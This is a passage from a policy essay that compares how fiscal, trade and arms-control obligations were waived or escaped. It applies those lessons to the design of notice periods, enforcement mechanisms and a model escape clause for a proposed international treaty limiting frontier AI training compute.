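| EU deficit procedure, 2003 | Finance ministers | No next step | Finance ministers | None | New deadline of 2005 | Waived |
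| EU deficit fines, 2016 | Finance ministers | Fine applies if the Commission proposes one | Commission | None | New deadlines | Waived |
| EU general escape clause, 2020 | Commission and ministers | Clause continues | Commission and ministers | None | None | Escaped |
| EU defence clause, 2025 | Ministers, at a country's request | Clause lapses | Commission and ministers | Separate reporting | 2028 | Escaped |
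| US spending cuts, 2013 | Budget office, by formula | Cuts apply | Congress | A new law | Two years per deal | Honoured, then rewritten |
| US pay-as-you-go cuts, 2025 | Budget office, by formula | Cuts apply | Congress | A new law, but no savings | None | Rewritten |
| Medicare doctors' fees, 2003–2014 | Medicare, by formula | Cuts apply | Congress | Usually savings elsewhere | One month to two years | Waived |
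| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Any party to the deal | Sanctions return | Security Council | A vote without a veto | Not applicable | Honoured by some states; others reneged, if the notice was valid |
| ABM and INF treaties | The state that leaves | Treaty continues | The state that leaves | Reasons and six months' notice | None | Withdrawn from |
| Mine Ban Convention, Ukraine | Ukraine | Ban continues | Nobody with power to rule | Formal objections | End of the military threat | Reneged on, according to the other members |
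| Trade safeguards | Importing government | Safeguard expires | Trade judges | Compensation or retaliation, in principle | Four to eight years | Escaped |
| US steel tariffs, 2018 | United States | Tariffs continue | United States; trade judges disagreed | None in the rules | None | Reneged on, according to the judges |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Pause applies | Anthropic | Its board's approval | None | Rewritten |
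| EU AI Act duties, 2026 | Nobody; the date was fixed | Duties apply | EU legislators | A new law | December 2027 and August 2028 | Rewritten |

Only two of the fourteen obligations, the 2013 cuts and the return of sanctions on Iran, took effect when they fell due, and both cases need qualification. Neither consequence required a further decision, and those who preferred it could stop others from cancelling it. Enough Republicans preferred the cuts to higher taxes, and the Western members of the Security Council could veto any resolution that kept Iran's sanctions lifted.

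Automatic consequences were much weaker without such a defender. The pay-as-you-go cuts, the Medicare fee cuts and the AI Act's duties would all have applied if nobody had acted, but nearly everyone with the power to cancel or postpone them wanted to. Germany's case was an exception of the opposite kind, because a consequence followed even though it was not automatic. The Council gave Germany formal notice in 2006, although nothing would have happened without a vote, and this time it had all the votes that had been missing in 2003.

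Evasion is most common where the people who decide whether a trigger has been met expect to face the consequences themselves. This describes the finance ministers in 2003, members of Congress who would have to answer for Medicare cuts, and Anthropic. Yet in 2016 ministers did find that Spain and Portugal had failed to act, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared its own research threshold met. In both cases a lenient consequence was available, which presumably made it easier to admit that the trigger had been met.

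Rulings by outside judges only sometimes make states comply. President Bush lifted his steel tariffs after losing before the WTO, but the United States kept later steel tariffs after losing there again. The Court of Justice annulled the pause that ministers had given France and Germany, but the two countries still got their extra year.

States use escape clauses less when they must give something up to do so, though this does not easily explain why they long refrained from using the GATT's security exception, which they could invoke without giving anything up. End dates also have a mixed record. Congress repeatedly renewed its short Medicare overrides, while the EU's clause eventually ended even though it had no set end date.

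Statistical work on budget rules gives the design argument some support. *Do National Fiscal Rules Support Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules?* (Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues, 2023) found that merely having a national rule made no apparent difference to whether a country met the EU's rules. Countries complied better if their national rule was well designed and they followed it. Alonso and colleagues also find that stronger rules go with more disciplined budgets. But a government that wants to control its spending is also more likely to write a strong rule, so some of the apparent effect of the rule is probably due to the government's existing wish to control spending.

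### Why no single percentage answers the question

Attackers usually prefer targets whose allies seem unlikely to defend them, so the alliances that face a test are weaker than average. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes work by Leeds and others on disputes between 1816 and 2000. States whose alliances involved close military coordination in peacetime were 23% less likely to become the target of a militarised dispute than states whose alliances required little coordination.

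An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a count. Suppose there are 100 strong alliances, whose members would honour their promises 90% of the time, and 100 weak ones, whose members would do so 30% of the time. Attackers attack 10 strong alliances and 40 weak ones.

| | Alliances | Tested | Honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Weak | 100 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 21 |

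The average alliance is 60% reliable, but a researcher who looks at the wars finds 21 promises kept out of 50, or 42%. In general, if group $i$ contains $n_i$ alliances, each with a chance $a_i$ of facing an attack and a chance $h_i$ of holding if it does, the expected result is roughly

$$\text{observed rate}=\frac{\sum_i n_i a_i h_i}{\sum_i n_i a_i}.$$

Now suppose that the strong alliances become so convincing that nobody attacks them. Only the weak ones are attacked, and the observed rate of honoured obligations drops to 12 out of 40, or 30%, even though alliances have become better at preventing war.

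Something like this may have happened after 1945. According to Storm, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before then but only 19% of those active afterwards, and NATO is among the many that never appear in the data. But selection can't be the whole explanation. In the example, the observed rate could never fall below 30%, the reliability of the weakest group. The actual rate was 14%, so most of the alliances that were tested failed, at least by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's strict definition.

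Other kinds of selection make promises look more reliable than they are. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require only consultation in a crisis, which is much easier to promise and deliver than fighting. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies also tend to have peaceful neighbours, so their promises are rarely triggered. A promise of support can also embolden the state that receives it. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* discusses the possibility that alliances prevent some disputes but make the remaining ones more severe, which would make helping an ally more burdensome.

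Budget rules have a milder version of the problem, because no adversary chooses which governments are tested. Governments that take the 3% limit seriously mostly stay below it and never enter the deficit procedure. That leaves the procedure with the governments that find the rule hardest to follow, so its success rate is a poor measure of how the rule affects countries like Denmark.

Governments can also avoid a recorded breach by changing the trigger beforehand. Congress has done this with the cuts required by the pay-as-you-go act, so the act's official record shows no obligations broken or honoured. IMF researchers found that two-thirds of countries had revised their budget rules, while deficits and debts remained well above the limits.

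Measures of compliance have to change when the rules do. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* applied the old one-twentieth debt rule until 2024. Since 2025, it has counted a government with debt above 90% of GDP as compliant if its debt ratio falls by one percentage point a year. For a country with Italy's debt, this lowered the required annual reduction from four points to one.

The rate also depends on what is counted. The Medicare formula cut doctors' fees in 2002, and Congress overrode its cuts for the next twelve years. Counted by year, the obligation was honoured once in thirteen, or once in eighteen if each of the 17 overriding laws is a separate failure. But Congress offset nearly all the cost of the overrides after 2004, so someone who cares about the budget could reasonably say that it mostly kept the promise.

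Failures attract more attention than compliance. The suspension of November 2003 led to a lawsuit, a court judgment and a large academic literature, while a government that keeps its deficit at 2.8% gets little notice. Most of the cases in the comparison table are well known because somebody objected to what happened, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often states honour their obligations. EU governments met the deficit rule 77% of the time from 2012 to 2019, a higher rate than the cases of France, Germany, Spain and Portugal would suggest.

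## Designing escape clauses for AI agreements

No binding limit on advanced AI exists, so no government has had to decide how a state should be allowed to get out of one. The two leading countries, the United States and China, have begun with smaller steps. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The dialogue was also meant to include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

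Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that they were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing announced so far limits the models either country may build.

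### What the proposals say about leaving

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than $10^{24}$ calculations and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would stop most of what the leading companies do. Any group of more than 16 high-end AI chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where it could keep running existing models.

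The draft has a supreme-interests clause like those in arms control treaties, and it requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the other parties may sabotage, seize or bomb its facilities. Scher and colleagues say these exit conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. A state that left would lose its say in the agreement but still be subject to the main restriction.

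Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much easier exit. Under the proposed agreement, the NATO countries and China would limit the computing power used to train a model. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to match them and started building a data centre, the signatories would need to be free of the limit before the data centre was finished. The quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the quickest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in an earlier sample of 86 agreements.

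| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events, as the state sees them | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Twelve months | Four months |
| Chips | Surrendered or disabled before exit | No requirement |
| After exit | Other parties may use force against dangerous projects | Left open |

Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would spend the five years working out when it would be safe to raise the limit. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This arrangement favours whichever party most wants the limit gone, since that party only has to keep refusing to agree. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. Finke also warns that AI developers would use the agreement's last months to prepare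 for the end of the restrictions.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty bound its members for about fourteen years. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the limits ended two years later, and a naval race followed, so the lock-in only delayed the race.

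*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty in which the duty to stop depends on what auditors find. Anyone training a model above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of the model, its security and the developer's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause the project if the risks were unacceptable. Most triggered commitments have no outside body to make this decision. However, it is unclear what the auditors would measure, since the paper acknowledges that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. The proposals it reviews also set the computing threshold anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range.

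AI companies have mostly asked governments to make a pause possible. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*. In a passage reproduced by Slashdot, it also wanted to prevent anyone from using a shared slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build those tools.

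A promise to stop once others have stopped gives each company a reason to wait. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a game-theory paper on this problem. If one company has to stop first, quick news of its decision helps, because rivals can respond sooner. But quick news also means that each company loses less by continuing until it sees that the others have stopped. When companies trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely. A common start date would not remove the temptation to wait, since each side could still delay for a few weeks to see what the others did.

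### Why an AI exit is harder to price

The best compensation for using a trade safeguard equals the harm it causes, as long as the government would rather pay than break the agreement. With AI, compensation equal to the harm would probably be so high that a government would rather break the agreement.

Suppose that letting one state train above the limit adds 1% to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the other parties $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of world output. The expected harm is

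$$0.01 \times \$1{,}000\text{ trillion} = \$10\text{ trillion}.$$

That is about a third of America's annual GDP, and a government asked to pay it would leave the agreement or cheat instead. The parties would also disagree about the risk. A party that put the risk at 0.1% would offer $1 trillion, while one that put it at 10% would demand $100 trillion. If the catastrophe happened, no payment could undo it, and there might be nobody left to receive the money.

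Retaliation is no better. A country that answers a steel tariff with a tariff of its own hurts the other country's exporters, but a country that answers a dangerous training run with another one adds to the danger for everyone, including itself.

A short lead makes payment even less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Finke estimates the gap at about seven months. If a lead of that size let one country dominate the technology, that country might then be strong enough to refuse to pay.

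Preparation to leave an AI agreement is also easier to hide. Importers notice a new tariff the day it starts, but a state that plans to leave an AI agreement can collect data and improve its algorithms without breaking the training limit. Scher and colleagues would ban much of this research. They expect determined intelligence services to notice large secret projects, but think small ones might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

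The two proposed notice periods respond to different dangers. Suppose that a data centre takes $b$ months to build and the notice period is $n$ months. A state secretly starts building $h$ months before it gives notice, its partners start on the day they receive it, and nobody may train above the limit until the notice ends. The departing state's head start is then

$$\min\bigl(h,\ \max(0,\ b-n)\bigr).$$

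If building takes twelve months and a state starts eight months before giving notice, a four-month notice period gives it an eight-month head start, which is longer than the estimated American lead. A twelve-month notice period removes that head start, because everyone has finished building by the time anyone may train.

The calculation changes if the danger comes from a country outside the agreement. If the signatories discover its data centre $d$ months after work begins, they will be free in time only if

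$$d+n\le b.$$

If the outsider needed four months to build, a twelve-month notice period would keep the parties bound for at least eight months after the outsider was ready. Even Finke's four-month notice period would be short enough only if the parties discovered the work on the day it began.

To protect against a partner, a notice period must be at least as long as the build time. To protect against an outsider, it must be shorter than the build time by however long detection takes, so no single period can do both. An agreement would do better with a long notice period for leaving and a separate escape clause that takes effect within weeks but permits much less than leaving does.

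### What could replace a price

Surrendering chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires, removes the main benefit of leaving. But a government that believes its survival is at stake will be reluctant to disarm first, and the governments most likely to comply are probably the ones that worry their partners least. If a state refuses, the others have to choose between attacking its data centres and accepting the breach. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

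They also mention three stronger options that they left out of the draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's.
- The parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.
- New chips could have locks that need regular approval from several parties to keep working.

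A killswitch would work fast and without the departing state's cooperation. It would also let a rival shut down computers that banks and hospitals rely on, perhaps during a dispute about something else. A hacker or a false alarm could also trigger it. Military planners would have a strong reason to use it at the start of a war, so it could make a crisis more dangerous.

Data centres in a third country are less exposed to a sudden attack by the other party, but the host has to be willing to act against a great power. The host would also gain a great deal of leverage over both parties, and neither would put its military computing there.

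Chips that need renewed permission to operate are the most promising of the three, because the penalty takes effect without a further decision. If a state leaves the agreement, the others stop approving its chips. This resembles the snapback of sanctions on Iran, but it doesn't depend on customs officers in reluctant countries to enforce it. The locks would cover only new chips, so inspectors would still have to check those already in use. Scher and colleagues warn that current monitoring technology probably has security flaws that would let owners get around it. China is also building up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne, and would have to put foreign locks on its own products.

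The rules on renewal would matter as much as the hardware. If every party had to approve renewal, any one of them could switch off everyone's chips by refusing, but if one approval were enough, an ally could keep a cheating state's chips running. A workable rule might renew each state's permission automatically unless an outside panel had found a breach, but then the panel's independence would be crucial.

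All of this technology is immature. Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's AI and that a damaged reputation is the main penalty for breaking the agreement. An agreement signed in the next year or two would probably have to work under those conditions.

### A model clause

A clause that drew on the older cases might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. Grounds. A party may train above the limit only if a state outside the agreement has done so or could do so within six months, or if another party has done so in breach of the agreement. A party cannot rely on a situation that it helped to create.
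2. Finding of fact. Nine technical experts decide within 14 days whether the alleged facts are more likely true than not. The United States and China each name three, and those six choose the other three before the agreement starts. Members stay until their successors take over. The panel may inspect any site at 24 hours' notice unless every party, including the one that made the allegation, agrees to stop it. If a state refuses access, the panel may treat the allegation against it as true.
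3. Cap. The party may train up to the level that the outsider or the cheat has reached or is about to reach, and never above three times the normal limit. It must use monitored facilities. Every other party may then do the same.
4. Expiry. The permission ends after six months. Renewal requires a new request and a new finding on the same test.
5. Leaving. A party that wants to leave the agreement gives twelve months' notice and its reasons. Until the last day, all limits and inspections continue for everyone, and the departing party may not build or equip large data centres. If it takes back its notice, it must start again with a full twelve months.
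6. Return. When the permission ends, training above the limit stops and the full obligations resume without a new ratification. Models trained under the permission stay in monitored facilities, and nobody may use them to develop stronger ones.

The grounds are narrow because broad, self-judging ones can excuse almost anything, as the American exit from the ABM Treaty showed. The last sentence of the first item follows the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances. Without that sentence, a party could secretly sell chips to a friendly outsider and then cite the outsider's progress as grounds for invoking the clause.

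The panel, not the parties, decides the facts, so the parties are not in the position of the finance ministers in 2003. Its membership rules are meant to prevent what happened to the sanctions monitors for Iran and the WTO's Appellate Body, which stopped working after governments blocked appointments. The inspection rule borrows from snapback, under which one determined state could guarantee that sanctions returned. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires inspections to have the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

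The cap and the expiry date come from the EU's defence clause, and they avoid the open-endedness of the clause the EU used in 2020. Estonia planned to use its whole defence allowance, so negotiators should assume that every party allowed three times the limit will use all of it.

The fifth item is meant to prevent a repeat of 2019, when the INF Treaty's notice period restrained neither side. The rule on taking back a notice would stop a state from suspending its withdrawal and later leaving on one day's notice, as North Korea claimed it could.

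The weakest part of an escape clause for AI is the return to compliance. The EU could reopen deficit procedures in 2024 because a government can cut its borrowing. Training a model is harder to reverse, because the model is easy to copy and its developers keep what they learned from building it. Storing the model in a monitored facility helps only if nobody has made a copy. Each use of the clause would therefore leave the parties somewhat closer to the danger, which is the best argument for keeping the cap low.

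### Three tests

In the first test, a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre that could exceed the limit in four months. The signatories discover it after one month. The table shows when they could respond under each rule, assuming they apply or give notice at once.

| Rule | Free to respond | Compared with the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' notice | Month 13 | Nine months late |
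| Finke's four months' notice | Month 5 | One month late |
| Model clause, 14-day finding | Month 1.5 | Two and a half months early |

The model clause works quickly in this case, and the signatories remain in the agreement. They would also have time to try better options first, such as cutting off the outsider's chip supply or offering it supervised access to AI if it joined.

However, one outsider's data centre could raise the limit for every member, much as one AI company's use of its exception could trigger another's. A threefold cap might also be too low to match a serious rival, or irrelevant if better algorithms let the outsider use less computing power. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think training thresholds may need revising every couple of months for that reason. If the rival went far beyond the cap, the clause would fail and the parties would have to renegotiate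 or leave.

In the second test, a party pleads economic emergency. This could easily happen, because a strict limit on training could send AI-linked shares down sharply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, and that a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares.

The request fails under the model clause because economic hardship is not a listed ground. The EU was right to give governments room to borrow in 2020, since borrowing helped to relieve the downturn, but a larger training run would do little for people who had lost their jobs. Allowing this ground would also invite repeated waivers, like those for Medicare doctors' fees. Finke assumes that the signatories would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for years, so every party could say in any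 year that the limit was making it poorer.

The parties could still help in other ways, such as compensating the worst-hit countries from a common fund. Monitored facilities are allowed to run existing models, so the parties could also approve more chips for that purpose. A government facing a crash and an election might break the limit anyway. But without an escape clause, it would at least have to do so openly, and other governments would have no clause to use later.

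In the third and hardest test, one party says a spy has told it about a secret training run in another party's territory, but it will not reveal the source. The INF Treaty collapsed over an accusation that nobody had the power to settle.

Under the model clause, the accuser only has to give the panel a location. Inspectors can arrive the next day, and a refusal counts against the accused. Similarly, the IAEA's request to inspect North Korea drew on intelligence from other governments, as Scher and colleagues note. North Korea then gave its first notice of withdrawal, so an inspection demand can also lead a guilty party to leave. A twelve-month notice period would at least preserve the inspectors' rights for a year.

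A clean inspection might not settle the matter. Suppose there is an even chance that the accused is cheating, and that an inspection would find a real violation 70% of the time (invented figures) and never find a false one. After an inspection that finds nothing, the chance of cheating is still

$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5}\approx 23\%.$$

A second clean inspection, if independent of the first, would bring the probability down to about 8%. A government told there was a 23% chance that its rival was secretly building superintelligence would be very tempted to act. The clause would keep it bound while it asked for more inspections. It could give notice, but would have to wait a year.

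A state could also abuse inspections by making false allegations to get a look at a rival's data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and requires both sides to approve the inspectors. A similar limit would be worth adding, although a cheat with enough secret sites could wait until its rival had used up the year's inspections.

### The strongest objections

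Great powers may never accept an outside panel. The United States already rejects WTO review of its security decisions, and Trump's comments in Shenzhen suggest that his administration would not welcome an international body with power over American AI. China would worry about a panel it could not control, especially if every other member of the agreement belonged to NATO. Scher and colleagues seem to have anticipated these objections. Their draft gives the two countries a veto over most important decisions and lets each run its own verification.

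The panel's narrow task makes it somewhat easier to accept. It decides whether a data centre exists or a training run took place, and leaves each government to judge what its security requires. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their missile sites under the INF Treaty, but those inspectors reported to their own governments and could not overrule them, as the panel could. Negotiators would probably drop the panel before any other part of the clause.

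A weaker version of the rest could let a party decide for itself that the grounds existed, while keeping the cap, the six-month expiry and the other parties' right to match its actions. That would resemble the GATT's security exception with limits added. But American tariffs since 2018 suggest that governments can stop using such an exception sparingly, and a single mistake might end an AI agreement.

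Strict exit terms could also keep states out of the agreement. A government may prefer not to sign if it would have to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal, accept a ban on preparation and admit inspectors at a day's notice. Scher and colleagues reply that members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would face export controls and perhaps worse. That would put a lot of pressure on a middle-sized country, but there would be no coalition to apply it until the United States and China had accepted the terms.

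States that do join may still cheat. They may also leave early or improvise a way out, as members of the Mine Ban Convention did. The model clause's six-month escape should relieve some of the pressure to do so, because it would give a frightened government a lawful option in the first few weeks. It would not help with a government that wanted to win the race and had no emergency to cite.

The opposite danger is that the escape becomes routine. The trigger "could do so within six months" is flawed because it relies on a forecast, as did Anthropic's 2024 exception for a rival "on track" to pass a threshold. Some country will usually have a growing stock of chips and an ambitious plan. If the panel accepted such weak evidence, the parties could renew their permission every six months, and the real limit would be three times the official one. That would be tolerable if the increase stopped there.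 But if negotiators treated the higher limit as the new baseline and allowed another tripling each time, the limit would be nine times the original after two rounds and 27 times after three.

Some of these objections conflict, so no wording can satisfy all of them. Once an agreement is in force, an escape clause that is too loose is probably worse than one that is too strict where the harm may be irreversible, because a government that has been refused an escape can ask again in a month. Before signature, however, a looser clause could be worth accepting if it brought in both the United States and China, because the treaty can't restrain them if they stay out.
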